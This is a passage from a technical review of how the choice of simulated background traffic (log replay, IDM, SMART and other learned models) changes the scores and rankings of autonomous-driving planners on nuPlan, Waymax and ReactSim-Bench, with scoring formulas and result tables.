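The rules can also miss the fault that IDM training encourages. Suppose a policy drives the test car straight across a junction in front of a car that has right of way, and in replay that car hits the test car in the side. Distelzweig and colleagues detect a lane change only when a car both overlaps several lanes and drifts sideways. The test car isn't drifting, so the policy isn't held at fault. Charraut and colleagues use a simpler version that assigns fault to any test car occupying several lanes, which might catch this case.

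Errors in the other direction are possible too. A replayed car may change lanes into a space that was empty in the recording but that the test car now occupies. If the test car's front touches it while closing the gap, the rules count the collision as the test car's fault, although a human driving the other car would probably have seen the test car and waited. Replayed pedestrians create the same problem, since any contact with them also counts as the test car's fault.

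### Cross-tests with stronger policies

Policies have improved a great deal since the Waymax experiment. V-Max's SAC policy had a total collision rate of 1.74% in replay, compared with 8.67% for the replay-trained DQN. The most thorough recent cross-test suggests that this improvement hasn't made the choice of traffic less important.

Distelzweig and colleagues trained a PPO policy with copies of itself driving the other cars. Training ran for 100 billion steps, over 3,000 times as many as the DQN's. They then tested the policy in 1,000 busy scenes from Waymo's data. Its at-fault collision rate was close to zero among copies of itself and about ten times higher among IDM cars, where it didn't fall steadily as training went on. A reward that also covered comfort and lane-keeping widened the gap.

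These are at-fault collisions, so little of the difference comes from replayed or simulated cars hitting the policy from behind. The result is therefore stronger evidence of a training effect than the Waymax table is. The policy's at-fault rate was highest in log replay, but replayed cars cutting in front of it may explain some of those collisions.

More reassuringly, the same study found that, within each set of scenes, changing the traffic changed the scores but not which of the four standard planners came first. The overall score runs from 0 to 100 and falls to zero for a scene in which the planner causes a collision, leaves the road or doesn't reach its goal. In the busy scenes, the PPO policy scored 59.5 among copies of itself, 46.7 with IDM cars and 38.8 in replay, but it beat the other three planners in all eight kinds of traffic tested. In 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, the winner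 was instead PDM, again in all eight. Because the score also depends on reaching the goal, these results don't show that a ranking by collisions alone would be as stable.

The DQN had fewer collisions among braking cars, but yielding traffic didn't make the test easier for every policy. PDM scored 34.0 in the busy scenes among aggressive cars and 16.5 among cautious ones, which tended to block its way. SMART, which learned by imitation, had more collisions among cautious and IDM cars.

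None of these studies trained a policy with IDM cars and then tested it in replay, so none directly repeats the most striking Waymax result. The next section covers the closest case, CaRL, a planner trained with IDM cars.

One response is to train a policy in several kinds of traffic. *DriveZero* (2026) mixes log replay and IDM cars with cars ahead that brake without warning. At the start of a scene, each vehicle ahead of the policy has a 3% chance of being one that may brake this way. Five times a second, each of these has a 5% chance of starting to brake, at up to 10 m/s², until it stops. A policy trained this way can't depend on every car behaving like an IDM car, but a test with the same three kinds of traffic would still match its training.

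## Fourteen nuPlan entries scored with three kinds of traffic

*When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen published planners on nuPlan, with the recorded human drive as a fourteenth entry. One of the planners, CaRL, learned to drive by trial and error among IDM cars, so it is the closest match to the IDM-trained policy in the Waymax experiment. Each planner drove among IDM cars and then among cars driven by SMART, a model trained on recorded human driving. The log-replay scores came from earlier papers. Almost every entry scored lower with SMART than with IDM cars. A month later, Peng and colleagues published a similar comparison using a different learned traffic model, and most of the learned planners scored higher.

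Both studies report nuPlan's closed-loop score, which is only partly a measure of safety.

### How nuPlan scores a drive

Each scenario lasts 15 seconds. Karnchanachari and colleagues multiply four pass-or-fail components by a weighted average of four others:

```
score = 100 · C · A · D · M · (5·T + 5·P + 4·S + 2·K) / 16
```

- `C` is 0 after an at-fault collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, 0.5 after hitting a single object such as a traffic cone, and otherwise 1.
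- `A` is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area, and otherwise 1.
- `D` is 0 if the car drives more than 6 m into oncoming traffic, 0.5 for 2 to 6 m, and otherwise 1.
- `M` is 0 if the car covers less than a fifth of the distance the recorded driver covered, and otherwise 1.
- `T` is 1 if the car always stays more than 0.95 s from a collision at current speeds and headings, and otherwise 0.
- `P` is the distance covered as a share of the recorded driver's, up to 1.
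- `S` drops from 1 towards 0 the more the car exceeds the speed limit.
- `K` is 1 if acceleration, jerk and similar quantities stay within comfortable limits, and otherwise 0.

The thresholds for `M` and `T` come from *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A planner's overall result is its average over all scenarios.

A car that gets too close to another but does everything else right scores 69. One that covers 60% of the distance the recorded driver covered, with no other fault, scores 87.5. A car scores 0 if it has an at-fault crash. It also scores 0 if it spends the whole scenario waiting behind a car that never moves, provided the recorded driver started moving.

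So a five-point fall in the average could mean five more crashes in every 100 scenarios, or no extra crashes and a car that covers 16% less of the recorded distance in every scenario. Distinguishing these cases requires the separate component scores. Karnchanachari and colleagues call the scoring an initial proposal with hand-tuned weights, and acknowledge that it rewards conservative driving. A cautious planner may therefore outscore one that drives like a person.

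### From IDM cars to SMART

SMART appeared in the Waymax tables as a planner, but here it drives the background cars. It works like a language model, with a vocabulary of 1,024 short motions in place of words. Every half second, it estimates the probability of each possible next motion for each car, given the road and what the cars have just done. Hagedorn and colleagues trained it on 150,000 nuPlan scenarios. In the tests, each car always took the most probable motion, which made the results repeatable.

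The evaluation used two sets of scenarios, Val14 and Test14-hard. Val14 has 1,090 scenarios spread over 14 types, such as lane changes and left turns. Test14-hard was built by running PDM-Closed, the hand-written planner from the Waymax comparisons, on 100 scenarios of each type and keeping the 20 on which it scored worst. Hybrid planners in the table combine a learned model with hand-written rules.

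| Entry | Kind | Val14, replay | Val14, IDM | Val14, SMART | Hard, IDM | Hard, SMART |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded human drive | – | 94 | 80 | 76 | 69 | 64 |
| IDM planner | Rule-based | 76 | 77 | 77 | 62 | 55 |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 93 | 93 | 89 | 76 | 74 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Hybrid | 93 | 93 | 89 | 76 | 72 |
| GameFormer | Hybrid | 81 | 82 | 78 | 70 | 62 |
| DTPP | Hybrid | 64 | 64 | 62 | 47 | 47 |
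| PLUTO | Hybrid | 93 | 87 | 84 | 76 | 69 |
| UrbanDriver | Imitation | 53 | 51 | 43 | 41 | 38 |
| GC-PGP | Imitation | 59 | 56 | 50 | 43 | 41 |
| PlanCNN | Imitation | 73 | 70 | 65 | 58 | 51 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 85 | 77 | 72 | 59 | 58 |
| PDM-Open | Imitation | 50 | 55 | 53 | 37 | 38 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 90 | 83 | 78 | 68 | 63 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement | 94 | 93 | 90 | 85 | 82 |

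On Val14, replacing IDM traffic with SMART lowered the scores of imitation-learned planners by 5.17 points on average, hybrids by 3.25 and rule-based planners by 2.0. On Test14-hard, the drops were 2.83, 4.75 and 4.5 points, respectively. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that imitation-learned planners deteriorate in simple scenarios, while rule-based planners deteriorate in hard scenarios that require interaction.

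The conclusion about rule-based planners rests on two planners with opposite results. The IDM planner, which drives the test car with the same formula as the IDM traffic, lost nothing on Val14 and 7 points on Test14-hard. PDM-Closed, a much stronger planner, lost 4 points on Val14 and only 2 on Test14-hard. The imitation-learned planners were more consistent, with four of the six losing less on Test14-hard. But they also had fewer points to lose there, since their average score among IDM cars was 51, compared with 65 on Val14.

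Hagedorn and colleagues also conclude that IDM traffic distorts the ranking of planners, but the distortion is slight on these two sets. Across the thirteen planners, the Val14 scores with IDM and with SMART correlate at 0.99, and the clearest change of order is near the bottom, where PDM-Open passes GC-PGP.

The averages don't show how the change in scores varied by type of scenario. In lane changes, turns and crossings at traffic lights, scores fell less than elsewhere or rose. Hagedorn and colleagues attribute this to IDM cars not reacting to vehicles in the next lane. The worst case is an IDM planner among IDM cars, because neither reacts to the other until both are in the same lane. For some manoeuvres, therefore, an IDM planner seems not to have the unfair advantage in IDM traffic that Karnchanachari and colleagues worried about.

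### CaRL and PDM-Closed

CaRL, which trained among IDM cars, scored 93 with IDM cars on Val14, 94 in replay and 90 with SMART, so it lost at most 3 points outside the traffic it trained in. On Test14-hard it also lost 3 points when the traffic changed to SMART. The Val14 drop is smaller than the Waymax result would lead one to expect, since that result suggests that a policy trained among IDM cars might do badly as soon as the other cars stop yielding.

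This is reassuring about CaRL, but the test differs from the Waymax experiment. It didn't include a version of CaRL trained in replay for comparison. The nuPlan score also leaves out hits from behind, which may have made up much of the Waymax policy's 25% collision rate. CaRL is a far better planner than that policy, and *CaRL* (2025), the paper that introduced it, reports 500 million training samples.

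Hagedorn and colleagues emphasise that CaRL beat PDM-Closed, which had led nuPlan for years, by 8 points on Test14-hard with SMART traffic. SMART had little to do with that lead, since CaRL was also 9 points ahead with IDM cars. The choice of scenarios probably mattered more, because Test14-hard consists of scenarios in which PDM-Closed did badly. On Val14, whose scenarios were not chosen that way, CaRL led by 1 point.

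### Lane changes in dense traffic

Scores dropped much more in the lane-change scenarios of interPlan, a benchmark of recorded scenes edited by hand to make them harder. Hagedorn and colleagues used ten scenarios at each of three traffic densities. The table gives some of the scores.

| Planner | Low, IDM | Low, SMART | High, IDM | High, SMART |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IDM planner | 63 | 59 | 63 | 53 |
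| PDM-Closed | 61 | 62 | 62 | 46 |
| PlanTF | 50 | 34 | 74 | 42 |
| GC-PGP | 27 | 35 | 61 | 0 |
| PlanCNN | 46 | 56 | 61 | 0 |
| Diffusion Planner | 40 | 21 | 16 | 27 |
| CaRL | 63 | 69 | 66 | 29 |

With ten scenarios, changing one from a perfect drive to a crash lowers the average by 10 points. Some of the numbers look like noise, such as CaRL's scores with IDM cars, which were 63 at low density, 38 at medium and 66 at high. Density can't easily explain that pattern. But the two zeros can't be noise of that kind, because a planner that averages 61 must have scored above zero in at least seven of the ten scenarios, and with SMART traffic both planners scored zero in all ten.

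Hagedorn and colleagues describe this as a tipping point for learned planners, while rule-based ones degrade more smoothly. The smoother decline is partly because PDM-Closed cannot change lanes. With IDM cars, it scores about 62 at any density, which is the score a planner gets for staying in its lane.

They attribute CaRL's loss of 37 points at high density to its training among IDM cars. In one dense scene, CaRL changes lanes abruptly inside a junction and collides with a SMART car. Training among IDM cars could produce this kind of habit. But PlanTF lost 32 points and PlanCNN 61, and both learned from recordings of human driving, so a planner can lose this much without training among IDM cars. The SMART cars may also contribute to the losses, because they learned from recorded traffic and were then placed in scenes with extra cars. ReactSim-Bench separately tests whether SMART responds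 sensibly to unfamiliar behaviour.

### Lost progress and lost safety

Distelzweig and colleagues ran their own planners in all three kinds of traffic and published the components separately. The table shows the results on Test14-hard for SPDM, a version of PDM-Closed that can change lanes.

| Component | Replay | IDM | SMART |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No at-fault collision (`C`) | 93.4 | 97.2 | 97.8 |
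| Time to collision (`T`) | 77.6 | 88.6 | 88.6 |
| Covered a fifth of the distance (`M`) | 95.6 | 94.9 | 88.2 |
| Progress (`P`) | 79.1 | 78.0 | 71.9 |
| Comfort (`K`) | 85.3 | 84.9 | 84.9 |

SPDM's overall score fell from 80.75 with IDM cars to 75.01 with SMART, but this doesn't seem to reflect less safe driving. The collision component was slightly better with SMART, by one or two scenarios, and the time-to-collision component was the same. SPDM got stuck more often, which could account for most of the fall. The share of scenarios in which it covered less than a fifth of the recorded distance rose from about 5% to 12%, and each of those scenarios scored zero.

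Of the three kinds of traffic, replay gave SPDM the highest rate of at-fault collisions, roughly 6.6% of scenarios compared with 2.8% for IDM. Some of the replay collisions probably happened because replayed cars moved into the test car's space, and the at-fault rules don't always filter these out.

In other scenarios SMART did expose unsafe driving. In the 30 interPlan lane changes, SPDM had no at-fault collisions with IDM cars and about two with SMART cars, and it came too close to another vehicle in one scenario with IDM and ten with SMART. Hagedorn and colleagues also report that the learned planners in their Val14 comparison lost points on collisions and time to collision as well as on progress and comfort. A lower score with SMART can therefore reflect a safety problem, but for a given planner and set of scenarios it may reflect only time spent waiting.

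### A second learned traffic model, with different results

Peng and colleagues built nuPlan-R around a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a path for each car. They don't use it for every car. At each step the simulator gives the surrounding vehicles an interaction score:

```
interaction = w_d · exp(−d / d0)
            + w_v · |relative speed| / (largest relative speed)
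            + w_h · (1 − |cos(difference in heading)|)
```

Here `d` is the distance to the test car, `d0` is a reference distance and the `w` terms are weights. The diffusion model drives the k cars with the highest scores, and the others stay on log replay. Peng and colleagues don't give the value of k. The heading term is largest for cars crossing at a right angle and zero for cars travelling in the same or opposite direction, so it favours crossing traffic over a car in the same lane.

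In nuPlan-R, four of the five learned planners scored higher than with IDM cars, while the two rule-based planners and the hybrid scored lower. PlanTF rose from 60.34 to 73.41 on Test14-hard, though it had fallen from 59 to 58 with SMART. PDM-Closed fell in both studies, from 75.19 to 67.33 in nuPlan-R and from 76 to 74 with SMART.

Peng and colleagues infer that rule-based planners exploit the simple behaviour of IDM cars and that learned planners interact better with realistic traffic. They also report success rates, which make any safety advantage of learned planners less clear. A planner succeeds in a scenario if it scores above zero, meaning it has no serious at-fault collision, doesn't drive off the road or far into oncoming traffic, and doesn't get stuck. On Test14-hard, PDM-Closed succeeded in 80.9% of scenarios and PlanTF in 79.4%. PlanTF scored higher overall because it averaged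 about 92 in the scenarios where it succeeded, compared with 83 for PDM-Closed.

### The recorded human drive as a control

For the recorded human drive, a controller steers the test car along the human driver's path, whatever the other cars do. The driving is the same in every test, so any change in its score must come from the traffic.

On Val14 the recorded drive scores 94 in replay. It may lose a few points because people speed. *Plan-R1* (2025) shows that two planners trained on human driving copy this habit. With IDM cars the score drops to 80, although the recorded driver finished the same trip on a real street without trouble. *CaRL* also reports two components of the score. One, apparently progress, stays at 99.0, as expected for a car that always covers the recorded distance. The other, most likely the collision component, falls from 98.8 to 85.6, which matches the whole drop in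 the score.

If that reading is right, the recorded drive has an at-fault collision in about 14% of scenarios with IDM cars. This is the braking-car example in reverse, because here the test car can't react. When an IDM car stops where the real one kept going, the test car drives into the back of it and is judged at fault. A human driver would have braked, so a planner that scores 93 in IDM traffic hasn't outperformed a human just because the recorded drive scores 80. The recorded drive's score mainly measures how far the traffic has moved from the recording in places where that affects the test car.

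The recorded drive, which follows a fixed path, lost 4 points on Val14 when SMART replaced IDM. The imitation-learned planners lost 5.17, only about a point more. On Test14-hard the recorded drive lost 5 points, more than the average loss of any of the three groups. The comparison is rough, because planners can avoid some conflicts that a car on a fixed path can't. Still, much of the planners' loss may come from SMART traffic straying further from the recording in ways that block or hit a car on its old route.

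The same control gives the opposite result in nuPlan-R. On Test14-random, a set of ordinary scenarios, the recorded drive scores 75.86 with IDM cars and 94.25 in nuPlan-R. On Test14-hard, its score rises from 68.80 to 85.85. These gains of 18 and 17 points are larger than any learned planner's. The recorded drive can't interact with other cars, so the learned planners' gains are weak evidence that they interact well.

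### Why the two traffic models disagree

The simplest explanation is that nuPlan-R behaves much like log replay. *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2023), which introduced PlanTF, gives the recorded drive replay scores of 94.03 on Test14-random and 85.96 on Test14-hard. The recorded drive's nuPlan-R scores are within about 0.2 points of these. The planners' nuPlan-R scores are also close to their replay scores. For Test14-hard, the next table combines the recorded drive's replay score with the planners' replay scores from Distelzweig and colleagues, the IDM and nuPlan-R scores from Peng and colleagues, and the SMART scores from Hagedorn and colleagues.

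| Entry | Replay | nuPlan-R | IDM | SMART |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded human drive | 86 | 86 | 69 | 64 |
| Diffusion Planner | 76 | 76 | 69 | 63 |
| PlanTF | 70 | 73 | 60 | 58 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 66 | 67 | 76 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | 65 | 67 | 75 | 74 |
| GC-PGP | 43 | 46 | 43 | 41 |

For these six entries, the nuPlan-R score differs from the replay score by 1.8 points on average and from the IDM score by 9.5. I left out UrbanDriver because the studies seem to have used different versions of it, with scores of 49 and 41 among IDM cars. PlanTF's results on the ordinary scenarios of Test14-random are similar. *CarPlanner* (2025) lists PlanTF at 86.48 in replay and 80.59 with IDM cars over its 261 scenarios, and PlanTF's nuPlan-R score of 84.98 is closer to the replay score.

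If nuPlan-R's traffic behaves much like replay, that would explain both which planners gained and why PDM-Closed fell. Planners that imitate human drivers tend to be where the recorded driver was, so they do well when the other cars are also where they were in the recording. PDM-Closed scores 93 on Val14 with both replay and IDM traffic, but on Test14-hard it scores 65 with replay and 75 with IDM. We would expect that gap if Test14-hard was built from the scenarios where PDM-Closed did worst in replay. Any traffic similar to replay would then reproduce those failures, and PDM-Closed would score poorly in nuPlan-R whether or not it had been exploiting IDM cars.

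nuPlan-R could stay close to the recording for two obvious reasons. All but k of the cars are on replay, and the diffusion model takes a goal for each car as an input, along with the car's past movements. Peng and colleagues don't say where the goals come from. If the goals are where the recorded cars ended up, the model will keep steering its cars back to the recording.

Traffic can stay close to the recording and still be realistic. If the test car drives exactly as the human did, realistic traffic should mostly not interfere with it, and nuPlan-R does better here than IDM or SMART. But replay also passes this check, though replayed cars react to nothing. Peng and colleagues do show simulated cars nudging around the test car and yielding to it, which replayed cars would never do. The scores can't show whether this happens often enough to matter when a planner leaves the recorded path.

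The simulator gives each SMART car its most probable next motion, which may explain part of the lower scores in SMART traffic. Suppose a car standing in a queue has a 30% chance of moving off in any half second. If the simulator drew motions at random according to their probabilities, the car would move off after about 1.7 seconds on average. If it always took the most probable motion, the car would stand still for as long as those odds lasted, with the test car stuck behind it. SPDM's lost progress fits this explanation, as does the passiveness that Bergamini and colleagues found in their learned traffic. But Hagedorn and colleagues describe SMART cars in turning lanes entering junctions much sooner than IDM cars do, so SMART isn't passive everywhere. Their software can also draw motions at random, which they suggest trying next. Repeating the Val14 runs that way would show how much of the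 drop in scores comes from always choosing the most probable motion.

Both teams present evidence that their traffic is more realistic than IDM. Hagedorn and colleagues report that SMART cars are on average 0.75 m from their recorded positions over 8 seconds, compared with 9.6 m for IDM. The small SMART distance is hard to reconcile with the recorded drive doing worse among SMART cars. The IDM figure comes from an earlier paper, so the two distances may not be comparable. The average over all cars can also be small even if the few cars near the test car leave their recorded paths, and it covers 8 seconds, while a test lasts 15. SMART scores 0.76 and IDM 0.62 on a realism measure from a Waymo competition, which covers speeds, interactions and staying on the road.

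Peng and colleagues compare the distribution of times to collision, among other things, and find their cars much closer to the recordings than IDM cars are. Traffic scores well on all of these measures if it resembles recorded traffic. None of them measures how the other cars respond when the test car does something the recorded driver didn't do, which is what the disagreement is about.

Replacing IDM with learned traffic either lowers PlanTF's score on Test14-hard by about 1 point or raises it by 13, depending on the learned model. At least one of the two models must bias the score, and neither study compares its results with driving among real people.

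### Score components that reward closeness to the recording

Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, offer a partial explanation that lies in the scoring. Some rules in driving benchmarks compare the test car with the recorded human. The recorded drive always gets full marks on such a rule, however well or badly anybody else drives. A planner's gap to the recorded human is therefore made up of two parts:

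```
total gap = points lost for differing from the recording
          + difference on all the other rules
```

To measure the two parts, they ran their own controller in 150 Waymo scenarios with IDM cars and scored it on 25 rules. It did 10.1 percentage points worse than the recorded drive on the two rules that compared its position with the recorded one. The average difference was only 0.04 points on the sixteen safety and traffic rules that made no reference to the recording, but the controller did worse on some of them. For example, its compliance with the speed limit was 2.3 points lower, and it left the drivable surface more often.

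Hajieghrary and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the shifts in both nuPlan studies. As traffic becomes more reactive, the recording becomes harder to follow, so a planner loses points on any score component tied to the recording, regardless of how well it drives.

The argument applies only partly to nuPlan. The nuPlan score doesn't penalise a car for taking a different path or lane. But `P` and `M` compare the distance it covers with the recorded driver's, so a planner that waits correctly behind a simulated car loses points if the real car had moved on. This is consistent with SPDM's result on Test14-hard, where those two components account for the loss. It can't explain why the recorded drive loses points with IDM and SMART traffic, because a car replaying that drive always covers the recorded distance.

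### When the choice of traffic changes the ranking

*NAVSIM* (2024) provides some evidence that the choice of traffic matters little for comparing planners. It tested whether an open-loop test that takes little compute could predict nuPlan's closed-loop score, by correlating the open-loop and closed-loop results of 151 planners in 396 scenarios. Replacing log replay with IDM cars in the closed-loop test had little effect on the correlations.

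The planners in that comparison ranged from ones that hold a constant speed to versions of PDM-Closed. Because they differed so much in quality, the traffic would have to change scores greatly to disturb the overall order. A correlation also ignores any shift that affects all planners equally. Of the 151 entries, 114 were variants of two learned planners, so most were closely related. *NAVSIM* also didn't test learned traffic. Its result agrees with the correlation of 0.99 between IDM and SMART scores, and both results come from planners that differ a lot.

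For planners of similar quality, the order can reverse. Distelzweig and colleagues developed a planner called BIBeR, which predicts how other drivers will respond to each of its options. They tested it in two versions. One relies on a prediction model trained on human driving. The other, BIBeR-CV, first discards options that look unsafe if every other car simply keeps its current speed and direction. In the 30 interPlan lane changes they scored as follows:

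| Planner | IDM | SMART |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BIBeR-CV | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| SPDM | 84.1 | 63.4 |
| BIBeR | 81.2 | 70.0 |

BIBeR comes last with IDM cars and first with SMART. Distelzweig and colleagues point out that a model trained on people can't reliably predict IDM cars, which don't drive like people, whereas assuming constant speed suits them well. A planner that expects human behaviour therefore does worse in IDM traffic. The reversal is based on only 30 scenarios, and BIBeR-CV beat BIBeR in both kinds of traffic on the three standard sets. In their main comparison with other planners, the researchers highlighted BIBeR-CV for replay and IDM traffic and used BIBeR for SMART.

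## ReactSim-Bench: whether learned traffic agents respond to an unexpected car

The realism measure on which SMART scored 0.76 and IDM 0.62 comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition for traffic models that began in 2023. Its organisers wanted traffic between replayed cars, which they considered far too aggressive, and IDM cars, which they considered too accommodating (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023, *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*). Waymo isn't running a formal competition in 2026, but according to its *Challenges* page the leaderboard is still open, and researchers still use the score to compare new traffic models.

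The score measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. Like the other realism measures in the nuPlan studies, it is weak evidence of how the traffic will respond to a test car that departs from the recording.

### How the challenge scores realism

Entrants in Waymo's *Sim Agents* challenge get a map and one second of recorded traffic, and simulate the next eight seconds 32 times. Their software moves every road user in the scene, including the test car. Under the current rules, the test car has to imitate the recording just as the others do.

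In the original version, the scoring software compares the simulated futures with the recorded one on nine measures, such as speed, distance to the nearest object, and whether a car collided or left the road. For each measure it builds a histogram of the simulated values and looks up how probable the recorded values are:

```
m_j   = exp( average over time steps of log p_j(recorded value) )

score = w_1·m_1 + w_2·m_2 + ... + w_9·m_9
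```

If 40% of a car's simulated speeds fall in the same bin as its recorded speed at some moment, `p` for that moment is 0.4. The weights `w` add up to 1.

Montali and colleagues also scored 32 copies of the recording itself, and they treat the resulting score of 0.722 as a practical upper limit for the 2023 competition. Traffic can therefore get the top score without reacting to anything, although entrants can't submit such copies because Waymo withholds the recorded futures.

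The score also doesn't reliably reward good driving. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse removed every collision and road departure from the recorded movements in 5,000 scenes. This cleaned version of human driving scored only 0.72, which would have ranked 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. Collisions and road departures carry half the weight in the version of the score that Cornelisse analysed, and the recordings contain many false ones caused by labelling errors. The score also ignores when events happen within the eight seconds, so a car that brakes too late for a merging vehicle can score as well as one that brakes in time, as long as there is no collision.

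### One model on both sides of an encounter

Suppose one car merges in front of another and the same model controls both. It learned both drivers' usual behaviour from the same recordings, so the merging car tends to pick a gap that the other car is about to leave. The challenge rules require the software to choose the test car's move separately from everyone else's at each step, using only what has happened so far. But both cars can still have the same driving habits, and neither encounters a driver with different ones. Montali and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest testing entries with planners that the entrant doesn't control.

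Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) tried the mildest version of such a test in *Beyond Simulation*. They made the test car follow its recorded path and let the model move everyone else. In one scene, when the TrafficBots model controlled all the cars, it sent the test car straight through a junction. The test car stopped for a yellow light when it followed its recorded path instead, and the simulated car behind ran into it.

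After this change, the realism score fell by more than 0.05 in 16.7% of scenarios for TrafficBots, 35.6% for GUMP and 0.6% for SMART, although GUMP had a higher realism score than TrafficBots. Schofield and colleagues attribute the difference to training. TrafficBots and GUMP were trained while controlling every car, whereas SMART was trained on recorded movements. When they retrained TrafficBots with about a tenth of the cars left on their recorded paths, the share of scenarios with such a drop fell to 7.2% and the model's realism score hardly changed.

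So SMART copes well with a test car that it doesn't control, at least while that car drives as the recorded driver did.

### Test cars on new paths

*ReactSim-Bench* covers the harder case, in which the test car departs from the recording. The researchers picked nuPlan scenes with other vehicles close by and ran Diffusion Planner, one of the planners from the nuPlan comparison, 16 times in each. To get varied paths, they withheld the planner's route and made its output more random. They filtered out paths that stayed too close to the recording, left the road, required impossible manoeuvres, involved too little interaction or ran into stationary or slow vehicles. They then checked the remaining paths by hand and kept at most one per scene.

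This left 2,636 scenarios. In 937 of them, the test car keeps roughly to its recorded path but drives at a different speed. In 900 it is in a different lateral position, for example because it changes lanes, and in 799 it heads in a different direction. When the other cars replay their recorded movements, at least one collides with the test car in 83.46% of scenarios.

Each test lasts eight seconds. The traffic model moves the other vehicles, and the test car follows its new path whatever they do. The main result is the number of vehicles per scenario that are at fault for colliding with the test car, usually because they drove into it. A vehicle is not at fault if it was standing still or if the test car hit it from behind. The table also gives the same count when the model moves every car, and the average distance between simulated and recorded positions in that easier test.

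| Traffic model | Distance from recording | Collisions, model moves all cars | Collisions, test car on new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-K | 0.80 m | 0.0095 | 0.1426 |
| SMART | 0.80 m | 0.0125 | 0.1419 |
| TrajTok | 0.83 m | 0.0099 | 0.1407 |
| VBD | 1.16 m | 0.0819 | 0.2276 |
| CTG | 1.94 m | 0.2527 | 0.6195 |
| MTR | 2.55 m | 0.0781 | 0.1457 |
| Log replay | – | – | 0.9829 |

SMART's count rose about elevenfold, from 0.0125 to 0.1419. That is still 86% below log replay, so SMART cars react to most of these conflicts. But someone who saw only the first count would expect far fewer collisions.

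Between the columns, the test car got both an outside controller and a path chosen to cause conflict. Schofield and colleagues tested the missing condition, an outside controller on the recorded path. SMART's score barely changed in their test, which suggests that most of the elevenfold rise comes from the unfamiliar path. The comparison is loose because they used Waymo's data and a different measure.

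The failures that *ReactSim-Bench* illustrates fit this explanation. In one, the test car joins a main road from a ramp earlier than the recorded car did. When CTG controls the car behind, that car continues much as it did in the recording and hits the test car. With CAT-K it slows down, but too little, and with TrajTok it brakes in time.

### Where realism and reactivity rank models differently

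MTR's driving differed most from the recordings, yet it had less than a quarter as many collisions with the unexpected car as CTG, and fewer than VBD. It avoided collisions nearly as well as SMART, which its low realism did not predict. A developer choosing traffic for a safety test would probably still not want MTR, because about 14% of its vehicles' movements needed steering sharper than the benchmark's limit for a real car, and it had more near misses than VBD.

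*ReactSim-Bench* also cites CAT-K, which is SMART with extra training, as a model that gained realism and lost a little reactivity. This example is much weaker, because the models effectively tie on collisions. Over 2,636 scenarios, the counts in the last column come to about 376 for CAT-K, 374 for SMART and 371 for TrajTok. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) lists their scores on Waymo's leaderboard measure as 0.7846, 0.7814 and 0.7852, respectively. Leaderboard gains of this size apparently bring little or no improvement in how the traffic reacts.

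*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) also reports a case in which the more realistic model drove less safely. A fine-tuned SMART model scored 0.755 for realism, against 0.725 for agents that had learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves, but it collided more often and completed fewer of its trips.

### How often the traffic model replans

Most of these models can plan several steps at once and carry them out before using new observations of the scene. In the main *ReactSim-Bench* test they replan twice a second, so a car travelling at 15 m/s covers 7.5 m between plans without being able to respond to anything new. This delay matters less when the model also controls the test car, because the test car is then following the same model's plan. When an outside planner controls the test car, the traffic model receives no information about what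 that car has done until it next replans. Replanning more than once a second generally reduced collisions in *ReactSim-Bench*, though not for every model.

The drawback is that each new plan starts from positions the model itself produced, so small errors build up and the scene looks less and less like the recordings the model learned from. This effect dominated in the 2023 challenge. One model that Montali and colleagues tested scored 0.575 when it replanned twice a second and 0.338 when it replanned ten times a second. Several entrants replanned less often to protect their scores, which also made their cars slower to react.

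Training can change which effect is stronger. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* compared two versions of a driving model. The version trained only on recordings collided more often when it replanned more than once every two seconds. The other version was trained in closed loop, where its own moves affected the situations it faced next, and it did best when it replanned every second.

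### What the collision counts can't measure

ReactSim-Bench uses scenarios selected for conflict, so 0.1419 is not the rate at which SMART cars would hit a planner in ordinary nuPlan tests. The selection was also meant to keep only conflicts that the other driver could reasonably avoid, but this was judged by looking at the scene. Nobody knows how many of SMART's 374 collisions a human driver would also have had.

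The test car is effectively on log replay with a new recording. Most planners would brake for a car that fails to yield, but the test car never does, so the count probably overstates how often such encounters end in a crash. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues avoid this problem by letting a separate planner drive the test car in nuPlan. With a rule-based planner, the test car's collision rate was 10.5% in AutoWorld's traffic and 34.5% in that of Nexus, an earlier model. With a learned planner, the rates were 13.1% and 38.3%. These rates include collisions that the planners caused, so they don't isolate the traffic's reactions. But each planner's collision rate was about three times as high in Nexus's traffic as in AutoWorld's, so at least one of the two models must give badly biased results.

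A low count of at-fault collisions in *ReactSim-Bench* doesn't show that the traffic drives like people, either. A stationary vehicle is never counted as at fault, so a simulator that froze every car would have no at-fault collisions. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether the traffic makes progress. This matters because Bergamini and colleagues found that learned traffic tends to wait too long. An agent also isn't counted as at fault if it brakes so abruptly that the test car hits it from behind.

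The test car's new path never happened, so there is no recording of how people responded to it. Makers of simulators that generate video face the same problem. In *ReactDrive*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare the reactions in their simulated traffic with those in five other systems, and the raters preferred the ReactDrive reactions in 96.0% of 623 comparisons. That is good evidence that the reactions look more plausible, but it doesn't establish how often real drivers would react that way, or how quickly.

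Recorded near misses between people would be a better check, because they show how a real driver responded to something unexpected. Researchers could put the traffic model in that driver's place and compare when each starts to brake. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of models of human timing in traffic, describes a reference driver with a fixed reaction time that braked later than real drivers had in near misses. A traffic model could likewise avoid the crash but brake earlier or later than a real driver would.

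### Agents that react too little or avoid too well

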